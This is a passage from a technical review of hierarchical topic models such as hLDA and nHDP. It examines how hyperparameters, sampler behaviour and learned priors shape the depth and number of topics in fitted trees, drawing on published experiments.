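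The model adds new levels for words that no topic on the path explains well, and a small m makes this easier. A small η encourages both extra levels and extra branches because once one occurrence of a word moves to a new topic, the next is much more likely to move there too.

### Other trees and their depth settings

*Tree-Structured Stick Breaking for Hierarchical Data*, by Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan, proposed the process that Eshima and Mochihashi later modified. It has one stick-breaking rule for branches and another for depth. In the basic version, each item (such as an image or a document) starts at the root and, at each node, either stops or continues to a child. Of the items that reach a node j steps below the root, the fraction that stops there is drawn from a Beta(1, λ^j α_0) distribution, with mean 1/(1 + λ^j α_0). A larger α_0 makes the tree deeper, and a λ below one makes stopping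 more likely with each step.

Adams and colleagues drew sample trees of fifty items under eight settings to show the effect. Their rule implies that an item descends α_0 steps on average when λ = 1, so one step at α_0 = 1 and five at α_0 = 5. When λ = 1/2, it descends an average of 1.9 steps at α_0 = 5 and 3.8 at α_0 = 25.

In this process, the prior on depth also depends on how many earlier items stopped at the same node and how many continued. Suppose that λ^j α_0 = 1 at a node where 30 items have stopped and 10 have continued. The next item to reach the node stops there with probability 31/42, or 74 per cent. If 10 had stopped and 30 had continued, the probability would be 26 per cent. One branch can therefore end early while another continues. In hLDA, the same m and π apply in every branch, so only the words can make one branch deeper than another.

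In the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) of Paisley and colleagues, each word takes its own path through a shared tree, and each document has its own probabilities over the paths. At every node, the probability that a word stops there is drawn separately for each document from a Beta(γ_1, γ_2) distribution (γ_1 and γ_2 are unrelated to the concentration γ). For their large collections, they chose γ_1 = 1/3 and γ_2 = 2/3, so that on average a third of the words that reach a node stop there and the rest continue.

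Their model has no depth limit in theory, but they limited every run to three levels below the root, saying they were more interested in the number of branches. For 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages, they allowed 20 nodes on the first level, 10 children for each of those nodes, and 5 for each of those children, which makes 1,220 topics. For three small sets of journal abstracts, the limits were 10, 7 and 5, which makes 430 topics, though the paper gives 420.

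Limits of this kind need not determine the result, because Paisley and colleagues set them above the number of topics they expected and the fitting procedure can leave nodes unused. Only a small subset of the 1,220 nodes was used for Wikipedia, which suggests that the tree had enough branches. But the fitted model had only three levels, and under the untruncated prior with the chosen γ_1 and γ_2, an expected (2/3)³, or 30 per cent, of the words would go below the third.

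Paisley and colleagues also varied γ_1 and γ_2 on Wikipedia, keeping their sum at one. The use of the tree shifted as expected from the prior, but not by much. Since all these trees had three levels, the experiment could only show how words moved among those levels.

*Nested Dictionary Learning for Hierarchical Organization of Imagery and Text* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) presents a sampler that infers both depth and width. The model closely resembles hLDA, with images in place of documents and small image patches in place of words. Each image follows one path, and each of its patches belongs to one level of that path. The fractions come from a Beta(1, α) distribution with α = 1, which is the same as setting m = 0.5 and π = 2.

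The sampler starts with a finite number of levels and treats the rest of the stick as a single option covering all deeper levels. When it proposes that option for a patch, it breaks the stick once more to make a new level, then accepts or rejects the move according to how well the level fits the patch. It can also remove levels that no patch uses. The starting tree therefore doesn't limit the number of levels, although it may still influence the result.

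With the settings on a common scale, the four models compare as follows.

| Model | Depth settings | Values in the main experiments | Mean fraction stopping at each level | Limit on levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hLDA, journal abstracts (Blei and colleagues) | m, π | 0.5, 100 | 1/2 | Three, including the root |
| Tree-structured stick breaking (Adams and colleagues) | α_0, λ | Sampled within fixed bounds | 1/(1 + λ^j α_0) | None |
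| nHDP, large collections (Paisley and colleagues) | γ_1, γ_2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3 | Three, below the root |
| Nested dictionary learning (Li and colleagues) | α | 1 | 1/2 | None |

Li and colleagues fitted trees to 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 698 images of faces and 320 photographs from a Microsoft collection. All three runs started from a tree with four levels. Paths were typically five levels deep for the digits and the faces, and the deepest path for the photographs had six levels.

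A photograph in the third set has room for 60 patches of the size Li and colleagues used. With α = 1, the expected deepest level under the prior alone is 5.7 for one such photograph and about 15 across all 320. The fitted maximum of six is much shallower than 15, so the prior did not determine the depth on its own. The images may have kept the tree shallow, but starting the sampler with four levels may have too, since it made only 250 passes and Li and colleagues discarded the first 150.

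### When a document skips a level

In hLDA, a document's path to the fourth level passes through the second and third, but none of its words need be assigned to those levels. Documents skip levels in this way more often when π is small. If m = 0.5 and ten of a document's words get past one level, the prior probability that none of them stops at the next is 18 per cent for π = 1 and about 0.15 per cent for π = 100. Blei and colleagues say that a larger π enforces the distinction between general and specific words and so makes trees easier to interpret. This may be partly because documents skip fewer levels.

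Skipping makes the depth of a document ambiguous. A document with words only on levels 1 and 4 has a path of length four but uses two topics. Adams and colleagues point out that a node in their model can lie on a popular path without holding any data of its own, and some of their sample trees contain such nodes. If no document uses a node, the text provides no direct evidence about its topic, but the node still adds one level to the depth of everything below it.

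A level can also hold many words without distinguishing between documents. If every document that passes through a node continues to the same child, parent and child cover the same documents, and the extra level only divides their vocabulary between two topics. This division may be useful, for instance if one topic collects general terms and the other technical ones, but it adds no subfield to the tree.

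The same level number can therefore mean different things in different branches or trees. Its meaning also depends on how the text was prepared. For the small sets of abstracts, which still contained stop words, Paisley and colleagues added a root topic that all documents shared. They removed stop words from the newspaper and Wikipedia collections and left out that topic, so the first level of those trees corresponds roughly to the second level of the trees for the abstracts.

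### Tests against a known depth

A fair test of inferred depth needs data from a tree of known depth and a fitting procedure that isn't given that depth. The simulations in the 2007 paper tested only how well the sampler recovered branches, because every tree had three levels and the sampler was limited to three. Blei and colleagues drew ten collections of 100 documents from hLDA itself and recovered the tree exactly in eight cases. In one of the other two, the sampler put a single document on the wrong path, and in the other it found a tree with a higher posterior probability than the true one.

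Li and colleagues tested whether their sampler could recover a tree's depth. They built a tree with four paths of different lengths, in which each topic was a pattern on a five-by-five grid, and generated 100 artificial images from it with 1,000 draws each. Starting from three paths of three levels, the sampler recovered both the depth and the branches of the tree. Starting with four or five paths worked about as well. With fewer than three or more than five, the recovered tree was close to the true one but less accurate.

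This is good evidence that a sampler can find the right depth under favourable conditions, but the conditions here were very favourable. Each image supplied about eight times as many draws as an average computer science abstract has words, and the topics were simple patterns on 25 cells rather than overlapping vocabularies of a thousand words or more. The test also used only one planted tree. Li and colleagues varied the number of starting paths but describe no run that started with a different number of levels. They used α = 1 throughout and say that many related settings gave similar results, but they do not report the depths found in those runs.

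## What happens to the tree when the settings change on the same text?

The calculations so far show the direction of each setting's effect on a tree, but they deal with one document at a time or with the prior alone. Measuring the effect on a whole collection requires fitting the model to the same text many times and changing one setting between fits. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021) did this for the topic–word parameter η in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*.

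### A thousandfold change in η

They chose four collections that people had already sorted by subject, to compare the fitted trees with human labels. Lenta has 8,630 articles from a Russian news agency, in 10 classes. 20 Newsgroups has 15,425 English posts from 20 discussion groups. The other two have labels on two levels. Balanced Web of Science has 11,967 abstracts of scientific papers in 7 domains and 33 narrower areas, and Balanced Amazon has 32,774 product reviews in 6 categories and 27 subcategories.

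Koltcov and colleagues fitted three-level hLDA with seven values of η between 0.001 and 1. They ran the sampler ten times at each value, because the number of topics varied even when the settings stayed the same. The table gives the smallest and largest number of topics in the ten runs, excluding the root, which is always a single topic.

| Collection and level | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 | Human labels |
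|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenta, 2nd level | 6–11 | 6–11 | 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Lenta, 3rd level | 31–67 | 13–30 | 5–7 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | none |
| Newsgroups, 2nd level | 288–358 | 81–111 | 6–11 | 4–9 | 3–5 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 20 |
| Newsgroups, 3rd level | 911–1,402 | 274–334 | 14–18 | 7–11 | 5–9 | 3–7 | 3–6 | none |
| Web of Science, 2nd level | 482–652 | 68–93 | 2–5 | 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
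| Web of Science, 3rd level | 1,751–2,242 | 325–453 | 6–13 | 3–7 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 33 |
| Amazon, 2nd level | 108–148 | 23–36 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Amazon, 3rd level | 561–654 | 108–122 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 2–3 | 27 |

On 20 Newsgroups, increasing η from 0.001 to 1 cuts the number of second-level topics by a factor of at least 72 and the number of third-level topics by a factor of at least 150. In the Web of Science tree, the number of third-level topics falls by a factor of about 600 to 1,100, almost in inverse proportion to η. The average third-level topic in that tree holds five to seven abstracts at η = 0.001, while at η = 1 two or three topics hold all 11,967 abstracts.

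The sampler's formula implies this direction for documents that repeat their distinctive words, but the size of the effect is harder to predict from it. Using the same model, software and abstracts, one person could report "about 550 fields of research" at η = 0.001 and another could report "two" at η = 1.

Chen and colleagues fitted a five-level tree to 131 million web pages and obtained 1,722 topics in all, while fewer than 12,000 scientific abstracts gave at least 2,200 at η = 0.001. The texts and algorithms also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of η, but it shows that tree size is a poor guide to the size or variety of a collection when the settings differ.

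Koltcov and colleagues did not vary the concentration parameter γ, and they fixed the depth at three. In their version of hLDA, an ordinary Dirichlet distribution governs the shares of the levels, and the software re-estimated that distribution's parameter in every run. Changing η could therefore also change how words spread over the levels, which may explain some of the effect in the table. The entry for Lenta at η = 1 must contain an error, because it lists three second-level topics but sometimes only two third-level topics, and every second-level topic in a three-level tree has at least one child.

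### What the text contributes

The same table contains the best evidence that the text affects the size of the tree. At η = 0.001, Lenta has 6 to 11 second-level topics and the Web of Science abstracts have 482 to 652, even though the settings the experimenters controlled were the same for both collections. This difference is about as large as the effect of η.

The contrast between these trees must come from the words or from how the sampler handles them, because the number of documents can't explain it. For any γ between 0.1 and 10, the prior expected number of second-level topics is at most about 20 per cent higher for Amazon, the largest of the four collections, than for Lenta, the smallest. Amazon also has almost three times as many documents as Web of Science, but about a quarter as many second-level topics at η = 0.001.

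This supports the claim that different texts yield different trees under the same settings. It is better evidence than the three journal collections of Blei and colleagues, because γ differed for the largest of those. But how much the trees differ also depends on η. At η = 0.01, the number of third-level topics ranges from 13–30 for Lenta to 325–453 for Web of Science. At η = 1, all four collections have between two and six, so the large η has removed nearly all the difference in these counts between Russian news, newsgroup posts, scientific abstracts and product reviews.

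Changing η can even reverse which collection has more topics. Web of Science has more second-level topics than 20 Newsgroups at η = 0.001 but fewer at η = 0.2, and the ranges don't overlap at either setting. A researcher using these counts to judge which collection covers more subjects would get opposite answers from the two settings.

The text also affects how sensitive the tree is to η. Between η = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the second level of the Lenta tree does not change, while that of the Web of Science tree shrinks by a factor of five or more. Koltcov and colleagues don't explain why Lenta is less sensitive. A long tail of rare words may encourage extra branches, since Lenta has the smallest vocabulary of the four collections, at 23,297 words, and the two collections with the largest vocabularies have the most topics at η = 0.001. But four collections are too few to confirm this, especially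 as they also differ in language, genre and preparation.

Only one level of one tree, Lenta's second, stays stable, and only over part of the range of η. It has 6 to 11 topics at two values of η ten times apart, which gives an analyst better grounds for reporting them than testing a single value would. Over the same interval, Lenta's third level roughly halves, from 31–67 topics to 13–30, and at η = 0.2 the second level shrinks to two or three.

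### Comparison with human labels

Koltcov and colleagues conclude that the numbers of topics from hLDA are far from the true numbers for their collections. This is slightly overstated for Lenta. They say that 7 to 10 topics can describe its documents, because some of the 10 classes are closely related, and hLDA found 6 to 11 second-level topics at both of the smallest values of η. It also produced a third level that the human labels lack, but this was unavoidable because the depth was fixed at three.

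For the other three collections, the number of labels falls between the topic counts at η = 0.01 and η = 0.2. 20 Newsgroups has 20 labels, while its tree has 81 to 111 second-level topics at η = 0.01 and 6 to 11 at η = 0.2. For Web of Science and Amazon, the number of labels falls in between at both levels. Koltcov and colleagues tried no values of η between these two, so a value around 0.05 might well have matched the labels on at least one level.

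Such a match would not support the claim that the data choose the number, because the analyst would have to know the correct number already to find the right η. A value that suits one collection also might not suit another. Koltcov and colleagues tested criteria for choosing η without the labels, including their own measure based on Rényi entropy, and found none that worked for hLDA.

The labels are also a questionable standard. Those for 20 Newsgroups come from the names of the discussion groups, and Koltcov and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 to 20 topics are enough, since some groups overlap. The full Web of Science collection has 134 narrow areas, while the balanced version has 33 because it omits areas with few documents. The full Amazon collection has 64 subcategories, and the version without the smaller ones has 27. In both cases, the "true" number of topics depends on how many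 documents a subject needs to count as a topic, and the very small topics in fitted trees create the same difficulty.

A label and an hLDA topic also describe slightly different things. A librarian can file an abstract under "machine learning" because of the paper's subject. The sampler groups abstracts by shared vocabulary, so abstracts from two research groups that write differently might end up on separate branches. The mismatch in the numbers is therefore weak evidence that any particular tree is wrong. The changes along each row of the table are stronger evidence, because we can interpret them without knowing the right number.

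### The journal abstracts under the same scrutiny

The trees that Blei and colleagues published for journal abstracts are small compared with these. The computer science tree has 25 topics and the psychology tree has 52, while the expected sizes under the prior alone are about 32 and 39. By direct calculation, the standard deviation of the tree's size under the prior is about 10 topics for computer science and 12 for psychology. Both fitted trees are thus within about one standard deviation of the expected size, so their sizes would not be surprising even if the words had no influence.

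The words still clearly determined which abstracts were grouped together, since the prior contains no information about databases or social psychology. But the number of branches may be close to what the prior alone would have produced, and these two counts can't rule that out.

The choice of settings makes the counts even harder to interpret. Blei and colleagues say their analysis of the journal abstracts was exploratory, and they advise that an analyst with that aim can try various settings. They do not list any settings they rejected. If they chose the settings to get a readable tree, the readable number of topics is not a finding about the abstracts.

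Vocabulary size largely explains why they could use η = 1.0 on the second level and 0.5 on the third, values at which Koltcov and colleagues found only a handful of topics in 20 Newsgroups. Their corpus has 1,539 terms, so η = 1.0 gives each second-level topic 1,539 imaginary tokens. On 20 Newsgroups, which has 50,965 terms, η = 0.03 gives the same total, and η = 0.015 matches the total for the third level. Both values fall between 0.01 and 0.2, the range over which the newsgroup tree goes from about a hundred second-level topics to about ten. Matching the totals is only a rough way to compare settings, but it shows that an η copied from a published paper can have a quite different effect on another corpus.

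With open depth and priors on the hyperparameters, the later trees grew to about 140 topics without any extra text. They came from a five-fold cross-validation, which divides the collection into five parts and fits the model to four of them at a time. Each tree was therefore fitted to about 429 abstracts, or roughly three per topic.

Depth alone could account for the increase. For 429 documents and γ = 1, the expected number of topics under the prior is 85 in a four-level tree and 188 in a five-level tree, and 140 lies between the two. A smaller η could also have had this effect without extra levels, as the newsgroup results show. Blei and colleagues did not report the new trees' depth or hyperparameter values, which might have helped show how much each contributed to the increase.

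### Different trees from the same settings

Another problem is that the size of the tree varies even when the text and η stay the same, as they did across the ten runs behind each range in the table. At η = 0.001, the largest second level for 20 Newsgroups has 24 per cent more topics than the smallest, and the largest third level has 54 per cent more. If the counts follow a bell curve, the range of ten runs is about three standard deviations wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 23 topics, or 7 per cent, for the second level.

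Koltcov and colleagues think this instability rules out hLDA for practical work, though they add that changing η can greatly reduce it. It does in absolute terms, since the number of topics on the second level of the newsgroup tree varies by 70 at η = 0.001 and by two at η = 1. But the trees become less stable in relative terms, because the number at η = 1 ranges from 2 to 4, a twofold difference. At η = 0.2, it ranges from 6 to 11, which would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to name the main subjects.

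For the larger trees, results vary little between runs compared with the effect of η. A single run of hLDA on 20 Newsgroups is enough to tell η = 0.001 from η = 0.01, because the ranges are far apart, but not to support a precise number such as 312.

Topic counts may also understate the instability, since two runs could both find 300 topics but divide the posts quite differently. Koltcov and colleagues write that repeated runs produce radically different structures, but their evidence for hLDA is only the numbers of topics. They left measuring how similar the topics are across runs for later work.

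Some variation between runs would be expected even from a correct sampler, because the posterior is a distribution over trees. But if that distribution covers anything from 288 to 358 second-level topics, one long run should move through the whole range. If each run instead settles near its own number and stays there, the spread reflects the runs' starting points and early random choices. The published ranges come from one number per run, so they can't show which of these is happening, but the way the sampler works makes it very plausible that each run settles near its own number.

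### Why the sampler gets stuck

The Gibbs sampler redraws a document's path while keeping each word on its current level. Chen and colleagues point out that this can trap a document on a poor path, because its words are already on levels that suit that path.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the trap can be. A document contains "gene" five times and "model" five times. On its current path, the second-level topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.1 and "model" 0.001, and the third-level topic reverses these values. The sampler has assigned every "gene" to the second level and every "model" to the third. On another path, the second-level topic gives "model" a probability of 0.2 and "gene" 0.001, and the third-level topic again reverses the values. If the words could change levels when the document changed paths, the new path would make the text about a thousand times more probable.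 But the levels stay fixed during the move, so the probability of each of the ten words drops from 0.1 to 0.001, and the new path makes the text 10²⁰ times less probable.

The sampler can in principle still escape, since every move has nonzero probability, but the ten words would first have to move to the wrong levels, and each word does that about once in a hundred draws. Escape is even less likely for documents of a realistic length.

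Whole branches can get stuck too. Suppose the sampler happened early on to put legal and medical articles under one second-level topic, with separate topics below it for contracts, courts, surgery and drugs. A better tree would have one branch for law and another for medicine. But the sampler moves one article at a time, so the first contracts article to leave has to start a new path. There, two empty topics replace the well-developed contracts topic and the mixed topic above it. Moving all the legal articles and their subtopics together would improve the tree, but no single step does.

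Chen and colleagues say that flat models can recover from such a mixture more easily than trees can. A flat model only has to create a new topic and let the misplaced documents gradually move into it, whereas a tree also has to move the branches below. They mention an earlier method by Wang and Blei that splits and merges topics in one step, but its running time typically grows with the square of the number of topics, so it is too slow for large trees.

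The usual checks on a sampler do not reveal this problem. Blei and colleagues ran their sampler for 10,000 passes over the computer science abstracts, discarded the first 2,000, and showed that the log-probability of the sampled trees soon lost its correlation with earlier values. That is good evidence that the sampler moved freely around the trees it had reached, but it gives no information about trees in regions the sampler never visited.

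They recommend restarting the sampler a handful of times and keeping the most probable result. Their aim is to describe the collection usefully rather than to understand the full posterior, and they say a local optimum is often enough for that. This seems reasonable for browsing a journal's archive, but less so for counting subfields, since a local optimum with 25 topics can be useful even if a more probable tree has 35.

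### Starting points and faster algorithms

If the sampler can't easily leave the region where it starts, the starting point becomes another setting. Chen and colleagues begin with an empty tree and add documents in small batches, placing each one according to those already in the tree. The order of the documents can change the fitted tree, because the first ones create the branches that later ones join, even though it doesn't affect the prior or the exact posterior.

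To reduce the risk of a bad start, Chen and colleagues changed how the sampler chooses paths during its first passes. They averaged over random assignments of the words to levels instead of using the current levels. In the example above, this would give the second path odds of about 970 to 1, allowing the document to move there. After the first passes, the sampler returns to its normal moves.

They judged the results by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts words it has not seen. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model predicts each word as well as a random guess among 1,000 equally likely words, so lower is better. On 3,000 *New York Times* articles, perplexity fell steadily as they extended the special starting phase, and they settled on 32 passes. Varying the number of random assignments in the average from 1 to 128 hardly changed the perplexity or the number of topics.

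The improvement implies that samplers with an ordinary start had been stopping at worse trees. It is less clear whether those trees were too large or too small. Chen and colleagues note that the number of topics varies between runs and between algorithms at the same settings, so they compared the perplexities of two algorithms across trees of many sizes rather than at a single setting.

Their comparison included a faster sampler that fixes every topic's word distribution at the start of each pass so that many processors can work at once. It represents the tree in the same way as an earlier variational method, which approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it. Both methods need a truncation, a fixed maximum number of children for each node. The faster sampler gave worse perplexities than the standard one.

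Chen and colleagues think a greater problem than the truncation arises when two processors both need a new topic. Both assign their documents to the same unused node, so two unrelated subjects end up as one topic. In a flat model, a program can sometimes fix this afterwards by matching the new topics from different processors, but nobody had a clear way to match topics in trees. An analyst who switched to such an algorithm to save time could therefore get a different number of topics without changing the text or the prior.

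The method they recommend updates small topics after every document but keeps the word distributions of large topics fixed during each pass. When they varied the size at which a topic counts as large, from a single document upwards, they retuned γ to keep the tree at about 500 topics. This suggests that the number of topics depends on this technical threshold.

### Could the algorithm explain the effect of η?

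Since the fitted trees depend on the algorithm, the sampler rather than the model may cause part of the effect in the table at the start. The narrow ranges don't rule this out, because ten runs with the same starting procedure can all err in the same direction, and the spread between them would show only the random part of the error.

Results from small values of η are the most suspect, because small values encourage new topics and a sampler that rarely merges topics might keep several copies of the same subject. Some of the 482 to 652 second-level topics for Web of Science could be such duplicates. To find out, one would have to read the topics or start a run from a much smaller tree and see whether it grew to the same size.

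The sampler does work on small problems, such as most of the simulated trees of Blei and colleagues. But they note that the small η in those simulations probably made the topics very different from one another. They expected trees to be harder to identify when topics are similar and words have several meanings, as is normal in real text. Koltcov and colleagues' collections are also 86 to 328 times as large as the simulated ones, which had 100 documents each.

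The direction of the effect is still secure, because it follows from the model's probability for a document's words, which any correct algorithm would have to respect. An error in the sampler might turn 200 topics into 300, or prevent the last few merges. But it seems unlikely to explain all of a drop from hundreds of topics to two, on three separate collections, in the direction that the model's equations imply. The exact factor by which the count drops is less certain, and the counts at η = 0.001 are better read as this software's output than as a measurement of the posterior.

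### Changing γ or the depth alone

No comparable table exists for γ or for depth in the hLDA experiments of Blei, Koltcov, Chen and their colleagues. The closest is Chen and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, in which they fitted four-level trees to the newspaper articles and to 1,500 papers from a machine-learning conference. They combined 13 values of γ, from about 0.0025 to 1, with 13 values of the topic–word parameter, from about 0.02 to 7.4 at the root and proportionally less below it. Many of these 169 combinations differ only in γ. But the published plots show perplexity against the number of topics, which measures how well trees of a given size predict new text, without showing which settings produced those trees.

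In a separate test of the starting phase, Chen and colleagues held the topic–word parameter fixed and varied γ, but they also varied the length of the phase and discussed the results in terms of perplexity. They routinely tune γ to reach 300 or 500 topics, which shows that it has a strong effect over a wide enough range. This doesn't show how much the tree would change if an analyst moved γ from 0.1 to 10, a range where the calculations for single documents suggest that a document's words usually outweigh γ. Running hLDA on one of the labelled collections at a few ordinary values of γ, with η fixed and several starting points for each value, would be an easy way to test this.

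The evidence on depth is a little better, but it comes from a different model. Eshima and Mochihashi's newsgroup tree grew more than sevenfold when they allowed it more than three levels. We can't assume the same growth for hLDA, which lacks their model's limit on splitting small topics.

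## Does learning the hyperparameters remove the dependence?

The number of topics can change a hundredfold with η, but an analyst doesn't have to fix η. Bayesians usually give an unknown quantity a prior and infer it from the data, and an analyst can do this for η, γ, m and π. The text would then seem to determine the settings, and through them the whole tree.

### A second layer of settings

Blei and colleagues use the following priors when they infer the hyperparameters of hLDA.

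| Setting | Prior | Numbers the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| m | Beta | 2 |
| π | Exponential | 1 |
| γ | Gamma | 2 |
| η | Exponential | 1 |

Between passes of the Gibbs sampler, the program proposes new values for the four hyperparameters and accepts or rejects them according to how well they fit the current tree. The analyst has to choose six other numbers instead, which the paper calls hyper-hyperparameters. Blei and colleagues say that these six influence the results less than fixed values of the original four would.

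They support this claim by citing a textbook, *Bayesian Theory* by Bernardo and Smith. They don't give the values they used for the six numbers or describe any experiment that varied them. Their one analysis with inferred settings, which produced the trees of about 140 topics, can't substitute for such an experiment because it also removed the limit on depth.

The claim is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how vague the second-layer priors are. The mathematics for γ is simple enough to check this.

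### What a tree reveals about γ

Consider a single restaurant with n documents at K tables. In the seating formula, γ appears only in the factor γ^K / [γ(γ + 1) … (γ + n − 1)], while the sizes of the tables appear in a separate factor. The posterior for γ is therefore proportional to

p(γ) × γ^K / [γ(γ + 1) … (γ + n − 1)],

where p(γ) is its prior. Escobar and West used this result in *Bayesian Density Estimation and Inference Using Mixtures* (1995) to infer the concentration parameter in flat mixtures. Once we know the number of groups and the number of items, nothing else in the data bears on γ. The words matter only because they helped to determine the groups.

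Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the second factor to zero shows that the best-fitting γ makes the expected number of groups under the prior equal to the current number. With 10,000 documents, the best-fitting γ is about 1 if the sampler has found 10 groups and about 10 if it has found 70. Because γ is fitted to the current number of groups, it can't provide independent evidence that the number is right.

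The groups also provide little information about γ. At γ = 1, even the true grouping of 10,000 documents would determine γ only to within a factor of about two in either direction, with 95 per cent confidence. A million documents would reduce that factor to 1.7. Precision improves slowly because the evidence comes from new groups, which become rarer as the collection grows.

We can now test the claim about the second layer. Suppose that 10,000 documents form 10 groups, and give γ an exponential prior with a mean of 0.1, 1 or 10. The posterior means are then 0.52, 1.03 and 1.15. A hundredfold change in the second-layer setting changes γ by a factor of only 2.2, which supports Blei and colleagues. But a gamma prior can also be narrow. With a shape parameter of 100, prior means of 0.1 and 10 lead to posterior means of about 0.11 and 6.3, so this prior is almost as rigid as a fixed value. (These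 are direct calculations from the formula above.)

Inferring γ also changes how adding groups affects the prior. With γ fixed, each additional group multiplies the prior probability of a grouping by γ, apart from the factor for group sizes. With γ inferred, the multiplier is the posterior mean of γ given the current number of groups, so it rises as groups are added. With 10,000 documents and an exponential prior on γ with mean 1, the multiplier is about 0.2 for two groups, 1 for ten and 9 for seventy. The prior therefore constrains the final number of groups less, and that number depends more on η.

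### One γ for the whole tree

A tree provides more evidence about γ than a single restaurant does, because all its nodes share the same γ. For a typical three-level tree with 10,000 documents and γ = 1, the 95 per cent uncertainty shrinks from a factor of two to about 35 per cent. About four fifths of the evidence comes from branching below the second-level nodes, and the rest from branching at the root.

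The extra precision is useful only if one γ suits every node. The trees that Koltcov and colleagues fitted to 20 Newsgroups at η = 0.01 suggest that it may not. The root of those trees had 81 to 111 branches for 15,425 posts, which, taken alone, would imply a γ between about 11 and 16. The second-level nodes had only about three children each, which implies a γ below 1. A single γ fitted to both levels would be about 1 or slightly less (the exact figure depends on how the posts are spread over the nodes). At that value, the expected number of root branches under the prior is ten or fewer, compared with about a hundred in the fitted trees.

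In such a tree, the inferred γ mostly describes the lower nodes but also applies to the root. An analyst could give each level its own γ, but would have to choose a prior for each, and the root's γ would again be known only to within a factor of about two.

### Learning η at the same time

The evidence about η comes from the word counts of the topics, and there is much more of it. In the earlier example of a topic that consists of one word repeated ten times, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the ten tokens are about 3 × 10¹⁵ times more probable at η = 0.01 than at η = 1. An exponential prior on η with mean 0.1 has a density about 20,000 times higher at 0.01 than at 1, while one with mean 10 has nearly the same density at both values. This difference between the priors is small compared with the evidence from even one concentrated topic, so the second-layer setting for η probably matters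 little in a collection of any size.

However, that evidence depends on the topics in the current tree. If the sampler has divided the text into many narrow topics, their word counts favour a small η, which makes it easier to open more narrow topics. The large number of branches also raises γ. If the sampler has instead found a few broad topics, their counts favour a larger η and the small number of branches lowers γ, so new topics are harder to open. There may therefore be two or more combinations of tree and hyperparameters in which the tree and the hyperparameters support each other.

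An exact calculation would avoid this problem because the posterior would weigh the combinations against each other. But the Gibbs sampler already has trouble moving a single branch, and to get from one combination to another it would have to rebuild much of the tree while η and γ still favour the old one. Blei and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler may explore more slowly when it also updates the hyperparameters. Nobody seems to have repeated the sevenfold comparison of η values with η inferred from very different starting values. That would show whether the runs converge on one tree size.

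Learning m and π has a clearer benefit. The program pools the level fractions across all documents, so the imaginary words it adds to each document reflect the collection rather than the analyst's guess.

### What happened when flat models learned their priors

The best experiments on learned priors used LDA, where the number of topics is fixed and the prior affects only how the model uses them. *Rethinking LDA* (Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, 2009) compared two kinds of prior. A symmetric prior gives all topics (or all words) equal weight in advance, while an asymmetric prior has a separate weight for each, which the program learns. Either kind can govern the topic shares of documents or the word probabilities of topics, which gives four combinations.

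They fitted all four models to 1,016 patent abstracts on carbon nanotechnology, 540 newsgroup posts and 1,768 *New York Times* articles. They ran each model five times with each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics, using 5,000 passes per run. They put broad gamma priors on the hyperparameters that control the strength of the models' priors, and inferred their values.

The best combination used an asymmetric prior for the topic shares and a symmetric prior for the words. On the patent abstracts with 50 topics, it made each word of unseen documents about 5 per cent more probable than the fully symmetric model did. When the model also learned separate weights for the words, they usually had almost no effect. The setting that controls how far those weights can depart from equality rose to a median of around e³⁰, at which the prior is symmetric for all practical purposes. Inference thus corrected a choice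 that the analyst would otherwise have had to make.

Wallach and colleagues then asked whether learned priors make the number of topics less important. They compared the topic assignments of larger models with those of a 25-topic model, using variation of information, a distance that is zero when two groupings of the words are identical. With the best-performing combination of priors, even the 100-topic model was closer to the 25-topic model than a symmetric model with 50 topics was. Seven topics in that 100-topic model held 80 per cent of the words from the largest topic in the 25-topic model, while the symmetric model spread them across many more.

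They conclude that analysts should worry less about choosing too many topics than too few, because the extra topics take only small pieces from the existing ones. Optimising the weights directly gave nearly the same results as averaging over them, and cut the time for a 25-topic model from over four hours to under half an hour.

The result for the largest topic is less impressive than it sounds, because that topic was very probably made up of function words, which hLDA would place at the root anyway. The patent abstracts still contained words like "the" and "of", and the asymmetric models collected these in a few heavily used topics. The published test of larger models also covers only the patents. With 50 topics, repeated runs under the winning prior gave much more similar topics on the patents (an average distance of 4.18 instead of 5.93), but only slightly more similar ones on the newsgroup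 posts (3.36 instead of 3.49), which had no function words.

So a learned prior can make a model less sensitive to a poorly chosen number of topics. This helps an analyst who wants stable themes, but it doesn't determine that number, which stayed at 100 in the 100-topic models.

### Choosing settings by marginal likelihood

Empirical Bayes methods avoid the second layer of priors. They use the setting with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the whole text under that setting, averaged over all the topics and assignments that the model allows. George and Doss (2018), in *Principled Selection of Hyperparameters in the Latent Dirichlet Allocation Model*, developed a way to find this setting for η and for α, which in their notation governs how many topics each document uses.

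They give several reasons for preferring this to a prior on the hyperparameters. A flat prior pushes the results towards large values and can produce a posterior whose total probability isn't finite, and a Gibbs sampler may run normally without revealing the problem. A gamma prior for each of η and α avoids this but requires choosing four new numbers. Xia and Doss, in *Scalable Hyperparameter Selection for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, go further and say that the choice of this prior can greatly influence the analysis, so two analysts may reach different conclusions. This contradicts the reassurance in the hLDA paper. The calculation for γ suggests that either claim can be right, depending on whether the priors are vague or narrow.

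The marginal likelihood is a sum over too many assignments to compute, but George and Doss estimate how it changes from one setting to another. They run a sampler at one setting, h₁. For each sampled set of topics and assignments, they divide its prior probability under another setting, h₂, by its prior probability under h₁. The average of these ratios converges to the marginal likelihood of h₂ divided by that of h₁. The probability of the words given the topics and assignments cancels because it is the same under both settings. The average is reliable only when h₁ and h₂ are close, so they let the sampler move around a grid of settings and combine the results.

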